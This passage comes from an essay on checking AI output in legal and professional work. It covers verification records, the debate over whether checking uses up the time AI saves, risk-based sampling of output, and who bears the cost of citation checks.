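| **Passage** | Overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on output | Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor its operation | None; Article 14 has no ninth paragraph |
| **Checker** | Compliance officer | Compliance officer | Compliance officer |
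| **Date** | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| **Remaining doubt** | Claim omits "as appropriate and proportionate"; confirm when the duty starts | Claim unsupported; Article 14(5) has a two-person rule for some biometric systems, so does the bank use any? | Claim fabricated; does another law set a period for keeping these records? |

An executive can confirm the result in a minute by reading the record, without repeating the search. The record also preserves the doubts about the claim if somebody deletes a "probably" from the draft.

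No trial seems to have tested whether teams that keep such records make fewer errors. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues that legal institutions use checklists and documented workflows as a substitute for evidence about how often tools fail. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material. A busy person can fill in a form without reading the source, and even someone who reads it can misjudge it, as the dermatologists did when they rated CORA's sources.

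The form is harder to fill in carelessly when the checker has to find the passage. The records could also supply some of the evidence Williams wants. Each claim that fails the check is a labelled example of an unsupported citation in the organisation's own field, the kind of example the flagging rule requires. After a year, a bank could count how often its tool misstated regulations and see which kinds of question led to those errors.

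At five minutes each, records for a memo with 40 claims would take more than three hours, so it would be sensible to record only the claims that could change the decision. Records also don't help with omissions from the draft.

### Can checking use up the time saved?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible. Net value here is the time a tool saves minus the work of verifying its output. Models can't distinguish true output from false, and users can't see how a model reached an answer. Lawyers must not mislead the court, so they have to verify everything by hand. As AI takes on more of the work, they have more to verify.

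In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis. He adds that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes can cost clients. The blog Above the Law agrees that legal errors are too expensive for lawyers to skimp on checking, but accepts that AI does well when less is at stake.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article in a Canadian online legal magazine, replies that checking memos by juniors and drafts by partners has always been part of a lawyer's job, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. The article also objects that Yuvaraj offers no measurements of how long any of this takes. A commenter answers that invented cases create a new kind of work, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, and textbooks don't cause that problem.

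Both sides have a point. Suppose a brief takes 12 hours without AI, five to find and read the cases and seven to write. With AI, the lawyer spends one hour on prompts, five reading the cases it cites and three editing, or nine in total. The reading isn't extra work, because the lawyer would have to read cases anyway. But if several cases don't support the argument and replacing them takes three hours, AI saves no time. Whether it saves time depends on how often it is wrong and how long its errors take to fix.

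Neither Yuvaraj nor Slaw provides those figures. The few timings from medicine are mixed. AI slowed doctors down in one trial and shortened consultations in another, and neither trial measured the time doctors spent verifying. Many organisations lack their own figures too. In a 2026 survey that Williams cites, 83% of in-house legal leaders couldn't measure whether their spending on AI was working.

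Yuvaraj's argument is strongest for court filings, where a lawyer has to read every authority and one invented case can lead to a sanction. It is weaker for work where a mistake does little harm or is immediately obvious, such as a first list of search terms.

### Sampling by risk

Reviewers can reduce the work by checking only part of the output. In e-discovery, lawyers sort large collections of documents to decide what to hand over to the other side. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes how they check samples from different categories of AI output before making final decisions.

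Sampling works well for large batches of similar items. If a lawyer checks 60 randomly chosen contract summaries and finds no errors, the error rate in the whole batch is probably below about 5%. (If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would have no errors less than one time in 20.) In a batch of 5,000, up to 250 summaries could still contain errors, which may be acceptable in an early survey but not in a merger.

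Sampling works badly for a single brief. If one of 40 citations is invented, a random sample of ten will miss it three times out of four. Williams says that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents, because each is a one-off piece of writing. That seems right for a legal argument but too strong for thousands of summaries made with the same tool and instructions.

It is better to choose what to check by risk than at random. To judge the risk, according to Williams, a lawyer would need to know how often a tool makes a given error, how much harm the error does, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. A dose in a discharge summary is worth checking before a date in the background section of a memo, even if the tool rarely gets doses wrong, because the patient may take the drug before anyone else checks the dose.

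The American Bar Association lets lawyers adjust their checking to the tool and the task, but Williams finds no adequate evidence on how often legal tools fail at particular tasks. Without it, lawyers can rank claims by how much harm an error would cause, but they mostly have to guess how likely each claim is to be wrong. When checking everything costs too much, Williams suggests options such as declining the task, not using the tool, or using it only for parts of the task where it is known to be reliable and its output is easy to check.

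### Cheaper checks, and who pays for them

Better tools could reduce the work each check takes. Products such as Clearbrief and CiteRight already audit drafts for citation errors. Verma's results allow a rough estimate of how much work this might save. In a brief with 40 citations, two of them to the wrong page, Claude Opus 4.6 with the stricter instructions would flag about four citations, including one or two of the errors. A reader who checked only those would open about four pages instead of 40 but would miss an error in about half of such briefs.

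That trade-off could be worthwhile for a policy analyst reading background reports. A lawyer has to read the cases anyway, so the tool is more useful afterwards as a second check that may catch something the lawyer missed. Verma didn't compare the tools with human review or measure the full cost of an audit, so we can only guess how much time they save.

A filer who skips the check saves time, but opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges often have to do it instead. People without lawyers may want to check but be unable to afford it. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. Canada's national database, CanLII, is free, so an Ontario tribunal could reasonably remark that verifying a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

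Princeton CITP recommends free access to all American court opinions and suggests that courts explore automatically screening filings when or before they arrive. Looking up citations once at the courthouse would take much less work than having several people search for the same invented case. But because today's free databases are incomplete, the software would sometimes flag real cases as invented, so a clerk should look up each flagged case in a commercial database before the court accuses anyone.
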